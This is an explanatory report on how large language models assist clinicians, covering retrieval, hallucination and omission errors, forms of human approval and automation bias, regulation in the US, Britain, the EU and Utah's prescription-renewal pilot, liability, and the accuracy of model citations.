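# Large language models as assistants to clinicians, with a human approving the final medical decision

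## What clinical language-model assistants do and what human authorisation means

A large language model (from here on, the model) is software, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to written or spoken requests. ChatGPT is the most familiar example. In this report, a clinician is anyone licensed to treat patients, such as a hospital consultant, a nurse practitioner or one of Kenya's clinical officers. Clinicians use these models to look up medical facts, summarise long records, draft notes and letters, and get a second opinion on difficult cases. The usual safeguard is human authorisation, which means that a clinician must approve the model's output before it takes effect on a patient.

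How much protection a clinician's approval gives depends on what the software did before the clinician read anything, and on which steps of a visit require approval. For example, a clinician can approve a prescription in good faith without seeing an old test result that was a reason not to prescribe the drug, because the software's summary left it out.

### How a model writes, and why it can be fluent and wrong

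A model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, several hundred times for an answer of ordinary length. For a request r and an answer made of tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on:

P(answer | r) = P(w1 | r) × P(w2 | r, w1) × P(w3 | r, w1, w2) × …

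Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, and none represents whether the finished sentence is true of the patient.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the words that followed, and adjust its internal numbers to make those words more probable. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

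A clinician might ask what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, a patient takes when the documents supplied with the request do not contain the dose. "5 mg twice daily" is still a probable answer from the model, because it is a standard dose that appears in many texts. Training often makes "the dose is not in these documents" the more probable answer, but it does not add a step that checks the answer against the record. A wrong dose also reads just like a right one, so the clinician cannot detect the error from the wording.

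The errors that matter most in what follows are hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is a statement by the model that its source material does not support. An omission is a fact that belongs in a note or summary but was left out. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes both in an assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its record system. In the pilot, one summary said the team was considering palliative care for a patient, which the notes did not mention. The attending physician flagged the line as a hallucination but added that the team was in fact considering it and had not yet written it down. A hallucination can therefore be true, and a reader can find it by checking the notes.

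Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the screen to check. Even so, when the Brussels clinicians gave a reason for marking an answer down, they chose omission six times out of 16 and hallucination once. These numbers are very small, and they probably understate omissions because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

### How the model reaches the record

Training does not give a model information about a clinician's current patient. That information is in the electronic health record, the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, prescriptions and letters. The model gets it through retrieval, in which other software fetches documents and gives them to the model so that it can base its answer on them and cite them.

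Griot and colleagues published their plumbing in useful detail. A clinician opens the assistant from inside the record, with one patient already selected. The record system (Epic, an American product) issues a pass that lets the assistant read only what that clinician may read. The software then assembles the request:

- It starts with the date, the clinician's name and role, the patient's age and sex, and lists of allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations, each with its recording date.
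- It adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's own files, stopping at 50,000 characters.
- It can add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other Brussels providers.
- For medical literature, the model writes a search query, the software runs it on a local copy of selected journal articles, and the model picks the three most relevant.

The answer appears with a list of the documents it draws on, and the clinician can open outside documents without leaving the record. The system runs entirely on the hospital's own server, which cost about $400,000, so patient data stay on site. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital using a smaller model could spend less than $50,000.

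Facts can be lost at each of those limits. *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026) reports that Joel Gordon, a family physician and chief medical information officer at UW Health, has compared the length of every patient's chart to *Moby-Dick*. Taken literally, that is over 200,000 words, or roughly 1.2 million characters, and a 50,000-character limit would leave room for about 4% of it. Gordon was exaggerating and works in a different country, but the order of magnitude shows why the choice of documents matters. In the Brussels pilot, one clinician noticed that answers drew on imaging reports and never on pathology. An indexing fault had kept the pathology results from reaching the model, so a better model would have made the same omission.

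### The roles proposed for the model

In 2023 advocates of clinical language models talked mostly about their potential. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an editorial from August 2026, they said models could summarise the medical literature, support decisions, improve patient education and help clinicians manage information overload. Since then developers have moved into documentation and patient messaging, and researchers have begun to run randomised trials.

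Much of the demand came from clinicians overloaded with record-keeping. Some physicians spend more than half their working time in the electronic health record, and emergency physicians at the Brussels hospital spent an average of 20 minutes per patient on documents alone. In workshops on what they wanted from a model, the hospital's physicians asked above all for quicker access to patient information, scientific literature and the hospital's own procedures. Using software to check clinicians' decisions is an older idea, and hospital systems have shown drug-interaction alerts for decades.

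| Role | What the model works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Information search | A medical question, with guidelines and papers | An answer with citations |
| Summarising | The patient's record | A short history or a draft discharge summary |
| Visit notes | A recording of the consultation, or the clinician's shorthand | A draft note |
| Messages and forms | A patient's message or an insurer's form, with the record | A draft reply, letter or request |
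| Second opinion | A description of the case | Possible diagnoses or treatments |
| Checking decisions | The clinician's own diagnosis, order or prescription | A warning, or nothing |

An ambient scribe is a tool that records the consultation and drafts the note from it. The first four rows look clerical. The last two are decision support, which is software that advises a clinician on diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient.

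### Where the decisions fall in one visit

In an invented example, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She takes apixaban, which lowers that risk but makes her bleed more easily. She has fallen at home and comes to see her physician.

The physician reads the model's half-page summary before she walks in. It covers the heartbeat, the apixaban and the fall, but omits a stomach bleed four years ago because the letter describing it was outside the document limit. During the visit, an ambient scribe records the conversation. The physician asks a reference tool how to weigh the risk of falls against the risk of stroke in someone on a blood thinner, then asks the assistant in the record to collect the inputs for a bleeding-risk score.

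A physician who had read about the bleed would have asked different questions, so not knowing about it has already influenced the direction of the visit before anyone has made a medical decision.

The physician then decides that the patient will stay on apixaban at the same dose, have a blood count, not have a head scan, and come back at once if she gets a headache. All four are final medical decisions, because each one changes, or deliberately leaves alone, what happens to the patient. Only the blood count necessarily produces an order for the physician to sign. The decision not to scan has no draft or approval step, although it may be the most consequential choice of the day because the patient is elderly and on a blood thinner.

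The physician's signature on the scribe's note approves a document rather than a treatment. But if the draft wrongly says "no history of bleeding" and the physician misses the error, it becomes part of the record, and the next summary will draw on it.

Geriatricians in Brussels used a language-model assistant to gather the inputs for a bleeding-risk score called HEMORR2HAGES. The assistant found the raw data but, by the physicians' account, misapplied parts of the score, counting general bleeding risk where they wanted evidence of active bleeding. One clinician wrote that its conclusion, to anticoagulate and watch closely, was still correct. Approving that conclusion would have been right, but it would have left the scoring error uncorrected for the next patient. In another case, a physician asked what could explain a patient's falling blood oxygen, and the assistant's list included tuberculosis,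 which the team had not considered. The physician commented that they would now rule it out, so a human decided to investigate a possibility that the model had suggested.

### Approval, supervision and review

A promise of "human oversight" can mean quite different arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the human does nothing.

Under prior approval, a prescription stays a draft until a clinician signs it. This is human authorisation in the strict sense, and engineers often call it having a human in the loop.

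When a human supervises with the power to intervene, the system acts unless the human stops it. For example, software might renew routine prescriptions by itself while a pharmacist watches the list and can stop any of them. This saves far more labour than having the pharmacist approve each renewal, but it works only if the pharmacist notices a bad renewal in time.

A reviewer who checks an action after it has been taken can only repair any damage or prevent similar cases. For example, a hospital might audit a sample of last month's notes or collect complaints.

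Prior approval is formally the strictest of these, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. A clinician may therefore sign off on a suggestion without properly assessing it.

The Brussels hospital used three layers of oversight. Clinicians read each answer before acting on it. A group of physicians with a special interest in the record system tried new versions of the model first. Every answer also had a rating button so that the project team could review errors later, but clinicians rarely used it. In the pilot, they rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch, they left 190 ratings in five months, fewer than one per hundred answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary ratings are not enough for monitoring on their own, and suggest sampling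 conversations systematically or having a second model look for unsafe answers. The low count is little evidence of how accurate the answers were, because busy clinicians move on without rating both when an answer is usable and when it is useless and they look the information up by hand.

Not everyone accepts that a human should make the final decision. Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, in August 2026 that AI alone may soon outperform physicians, and physicians working with AI, at five basic cognitive tasks of medicine. They call this prospect unsettling but probable, according to a summary by Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. If they are right, a clinician's approval could make some decisions worse. For now, regulation and liability are based on human supervision, according to the same summary.

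### How clinicians use these tools now

The largest body of evidence concerns OpenEvidence, an American service that answers medical questions typed in ordinary language and links its answers to published sources. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed its logs in *JAMA* in October 2026. Over the two and a half years to June 2026, 952,008 clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians, asked it about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. The growth rate means little because the starting figure is so small, but the final figure is large. Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. The average active user went from 18 questions a month to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

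The company claims higher use. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, cites the company's statement that about 400,000 US physicians consult the service daily. If physicians make up the same share of monthly users as of all users, the June 2026 total implies that about 410,000 physicians used the service in a month, so the daily figure seems too high.

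Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that decisions about patient care accounted for 51.9% of doctors' queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1%, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. A language model sorted the 38.8 million queries into categories, so differences of a few percentage points should not be given much weight.

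Most of the questions concern what to do for patients rather than paperwork, and many fall outside the asker's own field. The share of questions outside the asker's field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. Labelling probably accounts for some of this, since a question about a heart attack may count as cardiology even when it comes from an emergency physician, who treats heart attacks routinely. But the share was at least 35% in every specialty, and clinicians are poorly placed to spot wrong answers outside their own field. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduating were the heaviest users.

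The study describes use and has no data on whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot points out that *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company. These ties would matter more if the study made claims about quality.

The Brussels figures suggest more clerical use. The pilot involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, of whom 18 used the assistant daily and five gave up after a first look. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. Finding specific information accounted for 36.8% of conversations, summaries for 26.5%, note writing for 20.7% and decision support for 11.0%. The model itself classified the conversations using only their titles and opening messages, so one that began as a search and ended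 as a diagnostic discussion counts as a search.

The two patterns of use differ largely because the tools do. Clinicians use OpenEvidence to answer medical questions and the Brussels assistant to work through a patient's file. Neither pattern describes clinicians in general. In Brussels, "finding information" also included finding the inputs for that bleeding-risk score.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians for its 2026 study, and 81% reported using AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* (2026). The association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026) lists summaries of research and standards of care as the most common use, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Other uses included discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), visit notes and billing codes (28%), summaries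 of patients' charts (28%, up from 12%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%). The survey counted physicians, whereas the OpenEvidence study counted questions. It also covered AI in general, so the figure for diagnosis may include software that analyses scans.

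## Deciding what the model may do, and who answers for mistakes

Before a hospital switches on one of these assistants, somebody has to decide which tasks the model may do and how closely a clinician must check each one. It helps to ask how much harm an error does if nobody catches it, how fast a clinician can check the output against its source, and whether anyone can undo the result. The answers combine in a rough formula:

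expected harm = P(error) × P(clinician misses it) × harm left after any correction

In an invented example, 2% of drafts contain an error that matters and clinicians catch three quarters of those errors, so five drafts in 1,000 go out wrong. If a better model halves the error rate, but clinicians trust it more and miss half the errors, the result is still five in 1,000. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore not enough on its own to decide what the model may do.

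| Task | Harm from an uncaught error | Time to check | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a drug dose | Often serious | Under a minute, if the answer links to the right passage | Yes, until the patient takes the drug |
| Summarising a record before a visit | Anything from none to fatal | Minutes for what is there, hours for what is missing | Only if somebody finds the gap |
| Drafting the visit note | Usually small at first, larger once others rely on it | A few minutes, while the clinician remembers the visit | Yes, though copies may have spread |
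| Renewing a long-standing prescription | Small for a hay fever tablet, large for a blood thinner | A few minutes with the record open | Usually, if somebody notices early |

The summary is the hardest of these tasks for a physician to check, though it looks the most clerical. At an ordinary reading pace, she would need about 35 minutes to read the hospital documents that the Brussels assistant could take in, and about 14 hours to read a chart as long as *Moby-Dick*. With a patient waiting, she can check the statements in a summary but doesn't have time to search the whole chart for what it left out, so her approval offers little protection against omissions.

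Whether software may renew a prescription should depend on the drug. A hospital could reasonably let it renew hay fever tablets but require a physician to renew the anticoagulant apixaban.

### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

Lawmakers sort software mainly by whether it is a medical device. Developers generally need an outside body's agreement before they can sell any but the lowest-risk devices. Software not classed as a medical device reaches the clinic without that review, which leaves more of the checking to the clinician.

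In 2016 the US Congress took some decision support out of the definition. The exemption covers software that meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
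- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. This guidance does not bind developers, although the conditions themselves are law.

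Independent review is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients and users the product is for, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the clinician any missing or unexpected patient data. It also expects recommendations to be based on all material inputs. A list of citations helps a clinician check individual facts, but it does not show how the software weighed them or what information it never received, such as the pathology results in Brussels.

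The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review software's advice when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have time and automation bias grows under pressure. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid regulation as a device, while software that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours still counts as one. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Emergency physicians often make decisions near that threshold.

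The 2026 guidance loosened one rule. As the law firm Hooper Lundy explains, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. For example, software may name one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent treatment. Adding bad alternatives to the list would not make anyone safer. Still, a single answer is easiest to accept without thinking, so the change is in tension with the FDA's own warning about automation bias.

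The test also concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, so a product can pass even if most of its users never open a source. Reviewers do miss errors, as later sections show. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt.

California has added two rules, both in effect since 1 January 2025. Under AB 3030, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. This requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider read the drafts, but the statute does not define a sufficient review, so a patient could receive a message that a provider only glanced at, with no notice that AI wrote it.

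Under California's SB 1120, an insurer may refuse to pay for care as not medically necessary only if a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue makes that decision. Software may help, but it must use the individual patient's history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The legislature required a human decision here because a refusal could stop treatment, whereas it let human review replace a warning on messages, where a patient can write back.

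### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published on 29 July 2026, gives nine worked examples. An ambient scribe is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter, or suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud.

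In Britain, an AI scribe becomes a medical device if it adds "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, even if the clinician reviews them and the screen carries a disclaimer. It also becomes one if it can save notes and order tests without review. The United States is less strict, since a tool that lists possible diagnoses can escape regulation there if the clinician can review the basis for them.

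A maker's advertising can also affect whether a scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a scribe already makes judgements about relevance when it chooses what to include in a summary, and that those judgements can influence a diagnosis whatever the maker intended. The invented patient whose stomach bleed was left out of a summary supports this objection. The MHRA's rule is easier to apply, but it depends more on the maker's claims than on the scribe's risks.

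Buyers may also find conflicting advice. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats summarising with generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device, and the supplier registry it refers to requires products to be registered in at least the lowest device class. The MHRA's July document is newer and comes from the body that decides what counts as a device. NHS England and the MHRA confirmed the document's interpretation in a joint letter the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

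The letter leaves users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. Under the letter, hospital boards should also train staff, consider automation bias, and secure contractual rights to check performance when a supplier updates its model. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), patients do not need to give explicit consent to the use of a scribe in their own care, but staff must be open about using one.

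The Medical Device Regulation now governs clinical software in the European Union. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must certify it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause death or a serious deterioration in health. Unlike the American statute, the regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can review.

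The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs independent certification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

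These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so a vendor that advertises "Article 14 compliance" today is describing its preparation for them. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product have until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 14 is in section 2. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text is in the Official Journal.

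### Utah's experiment without prior approval

Utah has agreed to let software renew some prescriptions without a clinician approving them first. The software is from Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the programme as the first of its kind approved by an American state.

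The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a procedure for renewing prescriptions through a chatbot. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, the case goes to a physician. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

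Human review shrinks as the programme grows:

| Stage | Who checks the renewals |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | A physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Physicians review every decision afterwards |
| From then on | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a physician at any stage. Patients can ask for a physician too.

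Even if physicians found no serious errors among 250 renewals in the opening stage, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for a hay fever tablet, but may not be for apixaban, a blood thinner that is also on the approved list.

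The hypothetical 78-year-old could therefore request her blood thinner this way, and the software would have no information about her stomach bleed unless she mentioned it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's health record. But a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of apixaban and have a stroke, so any fair comparison has to count the renewals that physicians delay or never make.

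Doctronic's main evidence is a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its system and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The study tested the diagnosis of new complaints, not the safety of renewals, and Doctronic's chief executive and co-founder were among its authors.

Physicians were still authorising every request about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the software and its supervising clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office acknowledged having no robust evidence of benefit.

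Physicians were still reviewing all orders in July, although the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme. The board's head says they learned of it from the news. A panel of five AI specialists, none of them a physician, oversees the programme.

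Some experts believe the software is a device that needs the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Meanwhile, Utah's pilots had expanded by October to include the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

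### What the professional bodies want

The World Health Organization set out its position in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) and added guidance on large generative models in 2024. It wants humans to stay in control of medical decisions so that patients and clinicians keep their autonomy and somebody is accountable. It also warns that responsibility can spread across so many developers, hospitals and clinicians that nobody bears it. One remedy it discusses is to hold everyone involved in building and deploying a system jointly responsible, without first proving who was at fault for an error.

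The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist a physician's judgement. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm, and that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for those systems' failures. If an employer requires physicians to use a tool and thereby prevents them from reducing a risk, the association would hold the employer liable.

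The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making" of clinicians, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports. The college also wants physicians to be able to exercise clinical judgement when no AI tool is available, which requires them to keep practising it.

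In a *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and colleagues dispute the assumption that a human should approve the final decision. According to Medical Economics, they hold that language models already surpass physicians in at least five areas and predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with software improved results when the people were better at the task, but when the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone. They blame physicians' tendency to override good advice and the loss of skill that comes from relying on software.

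That is a problem for anyone who assumes a physician's approval guarantees safety. But the essay rests mostly on simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge, and in a real clinic the software can lack half the patient's record. Financial interests also matter in an argument for removing physicians from the process. One author runs the health company Curai, and another has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The professional bodies have an interest too, since they represent the people whose work is at stake.

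### Blamed for following, blamed for refusing

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of reasonable care, and harmed her as a result. The standard comes from what competent colleagues would do, and a clinician does not automatically meet it by following the software's recommendation.

Suppose the invented patient develops a bleed in the brain after her fall. If the model had advised against a head scan and the physician agreed, the patient's lawyer would ask why the physician followed the model despite the obvious risk in an elderly person on a blood thinner. If the model had advised a scan and the physician declined, the lawyer would show the court the logged warning. The physician might have had good reasons in either case, but the court would judge the decision knowing that harm followed, and the stored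 recommendation would make the alternative easy to see.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people judge physicians who accept or reject an AI system's advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a story in which the system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the physician. Participants favoured physicians both for giving standard care and for following the system's advice.

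In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
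|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality that the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| Was not used | 56% | 65% |

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants blamed the radiologist only slightly less often than when no AI was used, and the small differences could be chance. They blamed the radiologist much more often when the AI was right. Telling participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms reduced the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed from 73% to 49%. In the cancer story, the share fell only from 79% to 73%, which could be chance.

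These participants answered alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and the software read scans rather than writing text. In England, judges rather than juries decide medical negligence cases. The percentages therefore can't predict a verdict, but their direction matters for anyone installing software that warns clinicians, because a physician who fears a lawsuit has a reason to obey every warning, including the false ones, and order unnecessary scans. Hospitals should at least record how often a tool's warnings are wrong, so that physicians, and any court that later judges them, can take the error rate into account.

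### Does the signature carry blame without control?

Critics of human approval argue that it protects companies and hospitals more than patients. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In a similar complaint about AI scribes, Britain's Royal College of Physicians expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals now that many of these products are outside device law. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other critics object to the MHRA's ruling because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

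Those who would hold the clinician responsible for mistakes can argue that she has control over the decision, since she can question the patient, check the source, rewrite the draft or refuse to sign it. They can also argue that somebody has to answer to the patient, and that a physician who could approve drafts without consequences would have less reason to read them.

Legal liability can also fall on the healthcare organisation or the manufacturer, as well as the clinician. NHS England describes liability for these tools as "largely uncharted", but warns NHS organisations that they may be held liable if nobody can establish that another party is, because they can't delegate their duty of care to a supplier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect will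 be able to claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence.

Whether the charge holds depends on the task. A physician who signs a scribe's note was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for an invented symptom. She had no comparable chance to notice the stomach bleed that a summary left out. The people who set the document limit, and whoever decided that she should rely on the summary, are mainly responsible for that error.

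Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a physician's name still appears on each prescription renewal once the company's software sends them by itself. The state has promised not to discipline a physician who had no direct contact with the patient merely for being the named prescriber. The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic.

No such promise covers physicians who must approve each item, so the time they get matters. If a clinic gives a physician half an hour to approve 200 draft renewals, she has nine seconds for each, and the manager who set that schedule should share the blame for the errors she misses.

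## Looking up medical information

Clinicians approve an answer to a medical question by checking it against a source, so tools made for them usually include links to guidelines or papers. A link helps only if the linked document supports the sentence it is attached to. Whether it does depends on several steps the software takes to produce the answer, which the clinician normally doesn't see.

### From question to cited answer

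Companies mostly keep the designs of their products secret. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe theirs in full. Their assistant, CORA, answers questions about skin disease from 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 published case reports. It works in four steps:

1. **Search.** A model decides which of these collections to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
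2. **Fetching.** Software has already converted every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the query too and takes the 50 passages with the closest match.
3. **Sufficiency.** The model judges whether those passages are enough to answer the question. If they are not, it names what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for at most three rounds.
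4. **Answering.** Another program picks the ten best passages. The answering model has to rely on those alone and list the ones it used.

A common measure of closeness between a query q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A passage can score highly because it is on the same subject as the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

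### Where each step can fail

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examines these failures in the most detail. Eighteen medical experts listed the facts that an adequate answer to each of 200 questions must contain, then traced those facts through a conventional retrieval system. The two models that wrote the answers, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, are old now, but the retrieval results do not depend on them and are probably less dated.

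A search can miss the relevant evidence if the model's first guess at the diagnosis is wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks. The model first guessed parvovirus, a common childhood virus, and based its search on that, so it didn't retrieve the evidence for ehrlichiosis. A clinician who puts a suspected diagnosis into the question could presumably cause the same failure.

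Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages the software fetched contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of questions none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the software fetched passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

CORA's sufficiency check is meant to catch such cases. The assistant found enough material for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%), and Chanda and colleagues left the rest out of their comparisons. A product in a clinic would have to either report that it found too little, which will annoy users if it happens half the time, or answer anyway.

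A model may not use the relevant passages it is given. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and most of the fetched passages it cited were irrelevant. About 11% of its references, and 35% of Llama's, matched nothing the software had fetched. Kim and colleagues checked a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed.

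An invented reference is easier to expose than a real one that doesn't support the claim. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg is the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The study used a 400 mg dose but did not address whether that dose was safe. A physician who clicked the link would find a real paper that mentions both the drug and the dose, and could mistake it for support.

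One remedy is to make the model quote the sentence it relies on. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, 222 questions and four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The table shows results for four of the models, as shares of each model's clinical claims.

| Model | Claim has a word-for-word quote | Quote supports the whole claim | Support exists in the quote or elsewhere in what the model read |
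|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied its quotes accurately but often cut them too short. In one answer, it advised telling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The supporting quote covered the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week. The advice may well be right, but a clinician would have to look elsewhere to confirm when to start. Another model, GLM-5.2, gave exact doses of two statins but attached a quote that contained no doses.

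Most of the missing support was in text the model had already read, so developers should be able to fix much of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotes must support every point, most models improved, though a gap remained. A model wrote the questions from guidelines known to contain the answers, which makes the test easier than real use. A model also graded the support, although its grades agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. A fully supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

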